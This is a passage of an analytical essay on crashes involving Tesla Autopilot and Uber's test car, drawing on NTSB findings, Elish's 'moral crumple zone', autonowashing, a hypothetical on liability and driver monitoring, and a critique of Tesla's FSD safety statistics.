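Tesla had not designed Autopilot or the car's automatic emergency braking to recognise a vehicle crossing its path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). None of the companies that NHTSA contacted had designed emergency braking in cars up to the 2016 model year to respond to crossing traffic. An attentive driver could have compensated, because the two drivers in the collision had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

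Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, by sensing the slight turning force they applied. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six of those times it then sounded a chime. He always responded before the second, louder chime. At one point, the car didn't detect his hands for nearly six minutes.

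In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, but they learned from using the software that touching the wheel every few minutes was enough. Tesla also wrote that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads", meaning roads that traffic joins and leaves only by ramps. The road at Williston had ordinary junctions. The software could identify the type of road and used this to set a maximum speed, but it still let the driver use Autopilot there.

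The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to over-reliance on automation. It said the automation's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Investigators could not establish what he was doing instead of watching the road.

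Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, added that the manual's warning was ambiguous, since the road was arguably a highway, and that very few owners read manuals. He also criticised the name because the public might conclude from it that the car was doing everything, whereas airline pilots know that they still have a crucial job when an autopilot is on.

In September 2016 Tesla updated the software so that a driver who triggered three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. NHTSA had opened a defect investigation covering 43,781 Teslas, which it closed in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

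### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving his Tesla Model X to work on a motorway in Mountain View, California. An exit lane split off to his left, leaving a widening triangle of unused road that ended at a concrete barrier. The painted line between his lane and the triangle had faded.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autosteer steered left into the triangle about six seconds before the crash. Two seconds later, the cruise control no longer detected a car ahead, so it began to accelerate the car from 62 mph towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph. Its collision warning and emergency braking did not respond, because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles.

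The car detected no force on the wheel for 43 per cent of the last minute, including the last six seconds. Huang had received two visual alerts and one chime earlier in the trip, but none in the final 15 minutes. In those conditions the software let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes.

Huang's phone had a game open, and its data use was consistent with online play. It was not clear from the records whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving. Fortune (2024) reports that after his family sued Tesla, the company obtained a sworn statement from an Apple manager that the phone's data suggested "possible user interaction". The family's lawyers said Tesla had hidden its questioning of the manager until after the deadline for gathering evidence.

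Huang knew about the fault. Four days earlier he had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost driven him into the barrier again at the same junction. The car's records show two similar incidents that appear to have happened there. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

The driver had met the failure before, but that apparently didn't protect him enough, as in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's process-plant experiment. Tesla could argue that he knowingly took a risk, but general warnings in a manual are unlikely to keep other drivers alert if a driver who knew exactly where the system failed could still be caught out there.

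The NTSB gave the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car out of the lane, due to the system's limitations, and Huang's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to distraction, probably by the game, and over-reliance on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. A crash cushion in front of the barrier had been wrecked 11 days earlier, and the California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage. Huang would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

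### Delray Beach, 2019

On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 drove under a lorry's trailer at Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's 50-year-old driver. The crash closely resembled the one at Williston. The lorry had rolled past a stop sign and was crossing the highway, and the Tesla was doing 69 mph where the limit was 55.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* found that Autopilot's cameras did not consistently track the lorry as an object or threat, and that the emergency braking was still not designed for crossing traffic. The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. The car gave no warning because, at that speed, the first alert would have come only after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile.

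The NTSB again named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's over-reliance on automation as causes. This time it also said that Tesla had contributed by not limiting the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA by having no way to check that carmakers did so. The highway had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, so it was not the kind of road the manual described.

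The evidence of over-reliance is weaker here than at Williston. Investigators had only ten seconds of Autosteer use to examine, and the car may not detect hands resting lightly on the wheel. They inferred that the driver was not watching because an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to act. Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circular reasoning applies more to this case than to the others.

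### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car to drive itself eventually, but at the time an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Unlike the Tesla drivers, the operator was paid and trained by the company.

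The software detected Herzberg in good time but never correctly identified her. The sequence below includes its repeated changes of classification, which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also reported. The main sources for the sequence are the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the investigation.

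| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Changed the classification several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Treated her as a stationary object partly in the lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 seconds | Identified a moving bicycle on a collision course, and abandoned that plan |
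| 0.2 seconds | Alerted the operator and began to slow the car gently |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movements, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber also had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

The car did not brake hard even just before the crash. Uber had restricted emergency manoeuvres because the software sometimes reacted erratically to false alarms. If a crash was already unavoidable, the software left it to the operator to brake hard and reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving. It told investigators that Volvo's system and its own were incompatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. The NTSB accepted that experimental software will fail, but criticised Uber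 for removing a safeguard without fully replacing it. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber relied on a person to catch a failure within seconds.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards the centre console and looked up about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. In an early interview, she said she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display and had not used either of her phones until she called for help, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Investigators later concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on it. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the video and had been looking at work messages on her other phone.

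Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still used two. An Uber spokesperson said in 2018 that the second person had handled data, not safety. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors, so a colleague might not have spotted Herzberg any sooner. But a colleague would probably have noticed someone watching a video, and would have made it harder to start watching one. Uber also recorded the operator on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings for this kind of behaviour.

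The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency, all of which it traced to the company's safety culture. The division that ran the tests had no separate safety department and no formal safety plan. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

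Uber made extensive changes after the crash. It let the Volvo's own safety systems work alongside its software, and told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez, the employee Uber had asked to watch the road alone, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Hers was the only criminal conviction in the case.

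### What the NTSB asked for

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked carmakers to stop Level 2 systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for (their "operational design domain"). This did not require new technology, because cars could already identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data. But it would make the systems less useful to buyers, who could no longer switch them on wherever the car detected lane markings.

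The NTSB cannot order a recall or write a regulation. The table shows its main requests about Level 2 systems and the responses.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Limit systems to the conditions they were designed for (2017) | BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo | Five described what they were doing; Tesla did not formally reply |
| Find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged (2017) | The same six companies | Five replied; Tesla did not formally reply, but changed the timing of its alerts |
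| Verify that makers limit where systems work (2017) | NHTSA | Had no plans to do so |
| Assess whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse make it unreasonably dangerous (2020) | NHTSA | Opened an investigation in 2021; Tesla recalled over 2 million cars in 2023 |
| Develop standards for driver monitoring, then make them compulsory (2020) | NHTSA, with SAE helping on the standards | No compulsory standard by March 2026 |

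NHTSA said it would instead act if it found a pattern of safety defects. The Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, preferred voluntary guidance to "regulations that could stifle innovation". Early rules can lock in a poor technical solution, but a rule barring a system from roads its own maker considers unsuitable leaves the maker free to improve the system and then allow it on more roads.

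The NTSB called NHTSA's approach "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to happen. In its own 2016 guidance, NHTSA had said a system could be unreasonably dangerous if it did not account for foreseeable driver distraction. Yet according to the NTSB, when NHTSA investigated Autopilot it did not evaluate how many drivers misused the system or whether the alerts kept them engaged. The NTSB believed the Delray Beach crash might not have happened if NHTSA had acted on the 2017 recommendation. A limit based on road type would have kept Autosteer off that highway, although the lorry would still have pulled out.

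After the Tempe crash, the NTSB also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing self-driving cars on public roads. NHTSA's guidance had left these assessments voluntary. NHTSA (2020) replied in a letter the following March.

In its 2026 report on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found that the United States still had no federal guidelines for how carmakers should implement Level 2 systems. Both drivers were on roads that Ford had approved for hands-free driving when they stopped paying attention, so restricting where drivers can use these systems addresses only part of the problem.

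### Tesla's reply

Tesla told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate do not apply at Level 2, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The company said Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

Tesla's Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features. Before using Autosteer, drivers had to accept an on-screen message stating that the feature did not make the car autonomous and that they must keep their hands on the wheel. A shorter reminder appeared each time they switched it on. Tesla also labelled Autosteer "Beta", a term for unfinished software, and said the label was meant to encourage vigilance.

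Tesla made the same case in court, and by early 2024 it had won two California trials by arguing that the drivers had ignored its instructions. In the Huang case it said nobody disputed that he could have avoided the crash if he had been watching the road. That is a strong argument about what Huang should have done, but it is less relevant to what Tesla should have expected drivers to do. The NTSB wrote that Tesla had "created a system designed to fail" by relying entirely on drivers being attentive and well informed.

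The central issue in the lawsuit was foreseeable misuse, which means breaking the instructions in a way the maker could have predicted and designed against. US law bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in claims for damages, so the family's lawyers needed other evidence. They questioned Tesla's witnesses about McNeill's email. They also cited Musk's 2016 remark that Autopilot accidents were "far more likely for expert users", which suggests that he knew attention fades with experience.

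A Tesla employee and an expert hired by the company could not identify any research by Tesla before Huang's death on how well drivers took over when Autopilot failed. Yet a 2017 safety analysis by Tesla had relied on drivers being ready to brake quickly if the car steered unexpectedly. Tesla's lawyer had told the NTSB that the company had no data analysis of drivers' habits, and based its views on engineering experience, complaints and reviews of incidents. Tesla could collect records from its cars over the air, so it was much better placed than any driver to find out how often people stopped paying attention.

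Two law professors interviewed by Reuters disagreed about how much this would matter. Matthew Wansley said that if Tesla could reasonably foresee misuse, it had to design the system to prevent it. Richard Cupp thought Tesla might defeat the argument by showing that Huang had misused Autopilot intentionally. Kushner reports in *Paint It Black* that Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum the day before the trial was due to start, so no jury decided the question. In another case, a jury in 2025 held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019.

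## From 2015: the argument that automation shifts blame from maker to user

Tesla argued in these cases that the driver had agreed to supervise. Makers of aircraft autopilots had used a similar defence since at least the 1960s. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traced how American courts and regulators had assigned responsibility for automated aircraft and cruise control. The New York research institute Data & Society published it a few months before Tesla released Autopilot.

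### How courts treated autopilots

Newspapers promoted early autopilots as replacements for the pilot's skill. A 1916 headline announced a device that made airships "foolproof". In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, and Time magazine reported that the crew played cards and read books on the way. Even so, responsibility for accidents mostly stayed with whoever operated the aircraft rather than moving towards the designers of such systems.

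In a 1962 case about an airliner that flew into a mountain, the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. The court rejected the claim against the manufacturer, Bendix, because the equipment manual warned that this could happen. In 1975, another court blamed the pilot of a small plane that crashed in a jet's wake, partly because he had not switched on his autopilot. Milton Packin, a New Jersey motorist, contested a speeding ticket in 1969, arguing that the cruise control had been driving. The court held that a driver who hands a task to a device is still responsible for that task.

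Makers sometimes lost in court. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft where there was good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. But crashes usually destroy such evidence, and faults became harder to prove as electronic parts replaced mechanical ones.

Regulation also put the burden on pilots. An FAA rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft. FAA guidance on certifying autopilots for small aircraft allowed a pilot who had recognised a malfunction three seconds to start correcting it in cruise, and one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures. International regulators later made the same criticism of the four-second assumption behind the 737 MAX.

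The paper calls the human operator a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for actions shared by many people and machines. Its cases are illustrations, and it does not count how often each side won. The operator held liable was often an airline. In a 1968 case, for example, a passenger was hurt when an autopilot malfunctioned, and the appeals court required American Airlines to prove that it could not have prevented the accident. The history is therefore better evidence that the law spared makers than that it held individual pilots liable.

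### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) developed the idea further in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which gave the problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone intending it.

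Her main example from outside transport is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

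Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. A later Associated Press story mentioned the control room's design only at the end. The presidential commission stressed systemic problems and asked for better control rooms, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were using an instrument panel that other people had designed, in a plant whose managers had known for weeks about the trouble with the pipe.

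Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. If a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician delivered more. The press blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish points to several differences from Three Mile Island. The overdoses became public nearly two years after they began, by which time investigators had traced the fault. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. The machine had also failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the system at Three Mile Island had performed as designed.

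By these criteria, crashes involving partial driving automation are likely to produce moral crumple zones. They make the news at once, the driver could have looked up, and a Level 2 system that misses an obstacle may still have performed as its maker specified. Similarly, Elish argues that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

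Companies can also blame people who don't use the automated system. In announcements about its self-driving test cars, Google blamed other drivers for nearly all the collisions, many of which were rear-end crashes. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, but she has no data on how those drivers behaved.

Her paper is about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not analyse legal liability. She thinks perceptions can still affect the law, for instance if people don't make a claim because they believe they were at fault. Perceptions and legal findings can also differ. American news reports on Air France 447 focused on the pilots, but in 2026 a French appeal court held Airbus and Air France entirely responsible.

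The difficult part of the definition is "limited control". A driver watching a video could have prevented the crash by looking at the road, so the driver had a great deal of control at that moment, but no say in how the car handled obstacles or how long it allowed inattention. Elish told MIT Technology Review that regulators should consider whether the role a company gives its safety drivers is reasonable. This test is more useful than asking whether the person could have intervened, because the person nearly always could have. Judging by vigilance experiments since Mackworth's, it is not reasonable to ask someone to watch a nearly perfect machine alone for a whole shift, as Uber's test driver did in Tempe.

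### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with automated vehicles, popularised the word "autonowashing" in a 2020 paper. It is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look greener than it is. Gizmodo quotes her description of autonowashing as a gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and what it can do, including how much human supervision it needs.

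Dixon argues that when a company exaggerates in its advertising and journalists repeat its terms, buyers wrongly come to think they understand the system. They then trust it too much, take their hands off the wheel and stop paying full attention. TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020), an interview with Dixon, gives an example. In 2016 Mercedes-Benz advertised its E-Class with the question "Is the world truly ready for a vehicle that can drive itself?", although the car still needed a driver's supervision. Mercedes first defended the campaign against complaints that it was misleading, then withdrew it.

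Tesla has drawn more of this criticism, mainly for the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Dixon thinks many cases of autonowashing could break the US law against deceptive advertising. She wants manufacturers to adopt shared, plain terms, because SAE's levels were written for engineers and each brand names its system as it likes.

The link between advertising and dangerous driving is plausible but hard to prove. Differences in survey answers between owners of different brands don't prove it, because people choose their brand. TNW cites an American Automobile Association survey in which about 90 per cent of Americans surveyed were doubtful about self-driving cars. But someone can distrust driverless cars in general and still trust their own car after it has driven them to work every day for a year.

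### Four ways over-reliance can pay

A company can profit from users relying too much on its automation through higher sales, lower costs, a more pleasant product and reduced liability. Each of these requires different evidence to show and has a different remedy.

Sales rise if customers pay for an impression of autonomy. Tesla's accounts show how much the company now depends on Full Self-Driving, though not why people buy it. At the end of September 2026 it had 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's results (Liu, 2026). More than 75 per cent of new Teslas delivered in North America that quarter came with the supervised version. Tesla said subscription growth was one reason its margin on cars had improved. It needed the income because its operating profit had fallen by 56 per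 cent in a year, to 2.6 per cent of revenue.

Musk also has a personal stake. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts subscriptions as his 2025 pay award defines them, including customers who paid once upfront but excluding free trials. One of the award's operational targets is ten million active subscriptions, and Tesla was about 17 per cent of the way there by September. Each paying customer adds to the count, whether or not they watch the road. But the award also depends on Tesla's market value, which a series of well-publicised crashes could reduce.

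None of this proves that customers are misled. The same filing states that the software requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". People may subscribe because the software has improved, because it makes long journeys less tiring, or because Tesla has changed what it includes with the car. The figures show that Tesla has a motive to exaggerate, but evidence that it does so has to come from its advertising.

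Lower costs are easier to document. A company that expects people to catch the software's mistakes can spend less on training, staff or hardware. Boeing's promise to Southwest put a price on simulator training, and Uber halved the number of operators in its test cars. Carmakers can also save by leaving out a sensor. TNW points out that Tesla's steering-wheel sensor could miss a driver who had fallen asleep with their hands in place. Tracking the driver's eyes with a camera would have required an extra part in every car, or at least extra software.

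A product can also be more pleasant to use because it checks on the user less. Commercial pressure is probably strongest here, since customers notice unnecessary alerts but rarely notice when an alert prevents a crash. According to VectorShift's machine-written summary of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, Musk expected strong demand once the software allowed customers to text in the car. He had a product to sell, but his forecast suggests that he saw the duty to watch the road as a limit on sales. Tesla also encourages people to use the system more. In July 2026 it began letting owners view and share statistics on how much their cars had driven themselves, which it said made the software "more social and interactive".

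Finally, the maker can leave liability with the supervisor, which makes the other three more profitable. If Tesla paid for every crash in which a driver had stopped watching, an exaggerated name or a lenient alert would soon become expensive. The law also lets a company emphasise how much the car does in its advertising, then emphasise how much the driver must do in its manual and later through its lawyers. Elish found this contrast in Musk's remarks in 2015, when he said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but could not abdicate responsibility.

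### A hypothetical maker chooses how strictly to monitor drivers

An invented example shows why the maker's share of crash losses matters. Suppose a carmaker can set its driver monitoring at any level from 0, which never checks the driver, to 12, which reacts to every glance away from the road. At level 0, crashes caused by inattention cost society $300 million a year in total. Each additional level prevents $20 million of those losses.

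Strictness also annoys customers, and some buy another brand. Going from level 0 to level 1 costs the maker $1 million a year in lost profit. The next level costs another $3 million, the one after that $5 million, and so on, rising by $2 million each time. For simplicity, assume this lost profit is the only cost of strictness to anyone.

If the maker pays 20 per cent of crash losses, each level saves it $4 million. The first two levels cost $1 million and $3 million, so the maker adds them, but it stops there because the third costs $5 million. Society as a whole saves the full $20 million from each level, so adding levels is worthwhile up to level 10, which costs $19 million, but not level 11, which would cost $21 million.

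| Share of crash losses the maker pays | Level it chooses | Lost profit ($ million) | Crash losses ($ million) | Total cost to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 260 | 264 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 200 | 225 |
| 80% | 8 | 64 | 140 | 204 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

At a 20 per cent share, moving from level 2 to level 10 would make society $64 million a year better off but cost the maker $64 million. If the maker simply compares the complaints and lost sales with the claims it expects to pay, it stays at level 2.

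The gap narrows as the maker pays a larger share of crash losses, and the early increases narrow it most. When the maker pays nothing, society is $100 million a year worse off than it could be. Paying half removes $75 million of that, while going from 80 to 100 per cent removes only the last $4 million. Even when the maker pays for everything, $100 million of crash losses remain, because preventing more would cost more than it saved.

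The result depends on the assumption about lost profit. If strict monitoring also irritates careful drivers who keep their cars, the best level is lower than 10. If some of the lost customers wanted the car only because they thought it could drive itself, society is no worse off without those sales, and the best level is higher than 10. The example also leaves out how drivers would respond to a change in liability, the subject of one of the main objections.

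### What makers and their defenders reply

Drivers have duties too, and looking at the road takes very little effort. Many lawyers and economists think that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it with the least effort or expense, and in a single crash that often seems to be the driver. If makers paid for every loss, some drivers might also take less care. This argument is convincing when someone deliberately defeats a safeguard or starts watching a film at 70 mph. It is weaker for ordinary lapses, because the driver has to stay alert for thousands of uneventful hours to be looking at the right moment, while the maker can change the alerts once for every car it has sold.

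Elish and Hwang used this reasoning to argue for strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. They would apply it when a system works as designed but not as its user expects. A company could avoid this liability by disclosing how the system makes decisions and by giving users adequate guidance and controls. They also suggested special training for operators of self-driving vehicles, which courts could consider when dividing liability. Drivers would then keep some responsibility, and most legal systems can already split a loss between two parties at fault.

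Makers also face pressure outside the courts. Boeing lost far more from the grounding of the MAX than from its criminal penalty, and Dixon expects customers to turn away from brands that oversell. In the hypothetical, such losses count towards the maker's share, but their size varies. A grounding stops every aircraft of a type, whereas Tesla carried out its 2023 recall with a software update, which costs much less than a workshop repair. Car insurance puts little direct pressure on the maker, because the owner normally pays the premium. It affects the maker only if high premiums put buyers off or if insurers sue to recover what they have paid. Reputational pressure works best when buyers can compare the risks, and it protects pedestrians least because they are not the maker's customers.

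Heavy liability could also delay technology that saves lives. Marchant (2020), in a law article on automated vehicles, concludes that manufacturers are right to worry about liability. He accepts that they should pay for crashes their vehicles cause, but is concerned that they will often have to pay for other crashes too. An automated vehicle can avoid more collisions than a human driver, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the vehicle should have avoided it. Manufacturers' share of liability could therefore rise even as the number of crashes falls.

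The hypothetical partly supports Marchant. A maker that had to pay 120 per cent of the losses would choose level 12, and the total cost would be $204 million, the same as if it paid 80 per cent. It might also withdraw the product. But his argument fits fully automated vehicles best, because with partial automation the driver still shares the liability, so makers are more likely to pay too little than too much. Elish and Hwang add that clear rules can help an industry grow. Early American aviation companies lobbied for federal safety regulation because the public thought flying was for daredevils.

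### Makers that have accepted liability

Some companies have offered to take the blame. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes went further in 2022, when it launched Drive Pilot in Germany and said it would take responsibility for the driving while the system was on. Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system that at first worked only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In 2025 BYD, a Chinese carmaker, promised to cover losses caused by its automated parking in China.

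Each of these promises covered a system that did not yet exist or worked only in easy conditions. The hypothetical maker behaves the same way when it pays the full cost, which suggests that liability changes what companies are willing to release. But it also gives some support to the argument about delay. In January 2026, after weak demand and high costs, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in favour of a Level 2 system. The car could now steer itself in many more places, but customers became responsible for supervising it.

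The same contrast exists within Tesla. Liu reports that its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor by the end of September 2026. By then, customers in nine EU countries alone had driven about 100 million miles with the supervised software. The main reason for the difference is presumably that the technology is not ready to drive unsupervised everywhere, but a company that knows this is also deciding who bears the risk of the remaining mistakes.

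### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions: a case outside transport

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the machine had been operating properly, but Parliament abolished that requirement. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters over shortfalls in the accounts produced by its Horizon software. Under the presumption, they had to find evidence of faults, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the system's technical records. Many sub-postmasters had reported that Horizon's figures were wrong rather than over-relying on them, but the Post Office trusted the software instead. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in bulk. In January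 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption.

### Evidence that would count against the argument

Much of the argument rests on selected cases, so better data could overturn parts of it. Researchers could give drivers the same car with either a modest or a boastful description and record where they look. If both groups watched the road equally well, autonowashing would matter much less than Dixon believes. A maker's own records could show whether stricter monitoring reduces sales. If subscriptions held steady after the change, the conflict in the hypothetical would largely disappear.

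Testing the claim about liability requires counting verdicts and settlements, including confidential ones. If makers paid most of the losses from crashes that involved over-reliance, users would not be bearing the blame financially. The verdicts over the Cali and Key Largo crashes are some evidence of this, because they held the companies behind the technology partly responsible.

Companies that voluntarily adopt stricter monitoring are even harder to explain with this argument. General Motors launched its first hands-free system, Super Cruise, in 2017 with a camera that checked whether the driver was facing the road, although no US rule required one.

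## 2017 to 2026: the dispute over whether supervised driving is safer

Makers can admit that some drivers over-rely on their systems and still argue that supervised automation prevents more crashes than it causes. The crash rate with the system on includes crashes in which the driver had stopped watching. If that rate is lower than the rate for manual driving, the benefit has outweighed the harm from over-reliance. A list of fatal crashes cannot refute this argument, because it cannot include the crashes that the system prevented. The dispute is over whether the crash rate is lower with the system on, and whether the software is the reason.

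### Tesla's figures

Tesla has made the most detailed case that supervised driving is safer, using data from its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles on FSD in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

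For Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, the figure was one major collision every 2.2 million miles. Tesla put the US average at one every 660,000. FSD therefore looks eight times as safe as the average vehicle, but only 2.4 times as safe as a modern Tesla driven manually. By November 2026, according to the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

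In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD "being 10x safer" would increase sales. A Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management republished in May 2026, found that in its safety comparison Tesla counted its own cars' crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counted other vehicles' crashes if a vehicle was towed away. Many crashes that require a tow are too mild to set off an airbag.

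Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average vehicle. On that measure, Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times. Benedetti said other flaws in the comparison meant FSD was not necessarily three times safer. One flaw is that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack safety features now common across the industry.

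Tesla defends its method by saying the federal database of towed vehicles is the closest match to its own major collisions. It also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, so official data may understate how often ordinary drivers crash. But according to Reuters, the same database records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have compared airbag deployments directly.

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked the claims that FSD was seven or ten times safer. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they argued that misleading statistics can lead drivers to rely too much on the software.

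Tesla says the most valid comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and those under manual control. This avoids comparing crashes counted by airbag deployment with crashes counted by whether a vehicle was towed, and it removes most of the difference in the cars' ages, but it doesn't account for differences in where people drive with and without FSD.

### A worked example: the effect of motorway miles

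The best evidence on this is in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application to sell FSD in Europe. The table shows the dossier's North American figures for January to October 2025. The manual column covers Teslas with active safety features.

| Type of road | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Major collisions per million miles, FSD |
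|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 46% | 63% | 0.213 | 0.118 |
| Main through roads | 10% | 11% | 0.459 | 0.144 |
| Busier urban streets | 33% | 22% | 0.760 | 0.383 |
| Local access streets | 11% | 4% | 0.999 | 0.597 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.507 | 0.200 |

Across all roads, the FSD rate is 61 per cent lower than the manual rate. But motorways have the fewest collisions per mile, and FSD covers more of its miles on them. To see how much this matters, apply the manual rates to FSD's mix of roads:

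0.63 × 0.213 + 0.11 × 0.459 + 0.22 × 0.760 + 0.04 × 0.999 ≈ 0.39

Manual drivers would therefore have 22 per cent fewer major collisions per mile if they drove on the same mix of roads as FSD, with no help from the software. Compared with this adjusted rate of 0.39, the FSD rate is 49 per cent lower, rather than 61 per cent.

The distortion is worse for a system that people use only on motorways. If drivers switched on a device that did nothing whenever they joined a motorway, the collision rate with it on would be 0.213 per million miles, against 0.507 for manual driving on all roads, and its maker could advertise it as 2.4 times safer. The "10 times" claim included miles on Autopilot, which Tesla intends for motorways.

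The same effect can make a system look worse. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven on roads other than motorways rose from 36 to 42 per cent between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. At the rates in the table, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7 per cent even if the software and its drivers had not changed.

### What could explain the remaining gap

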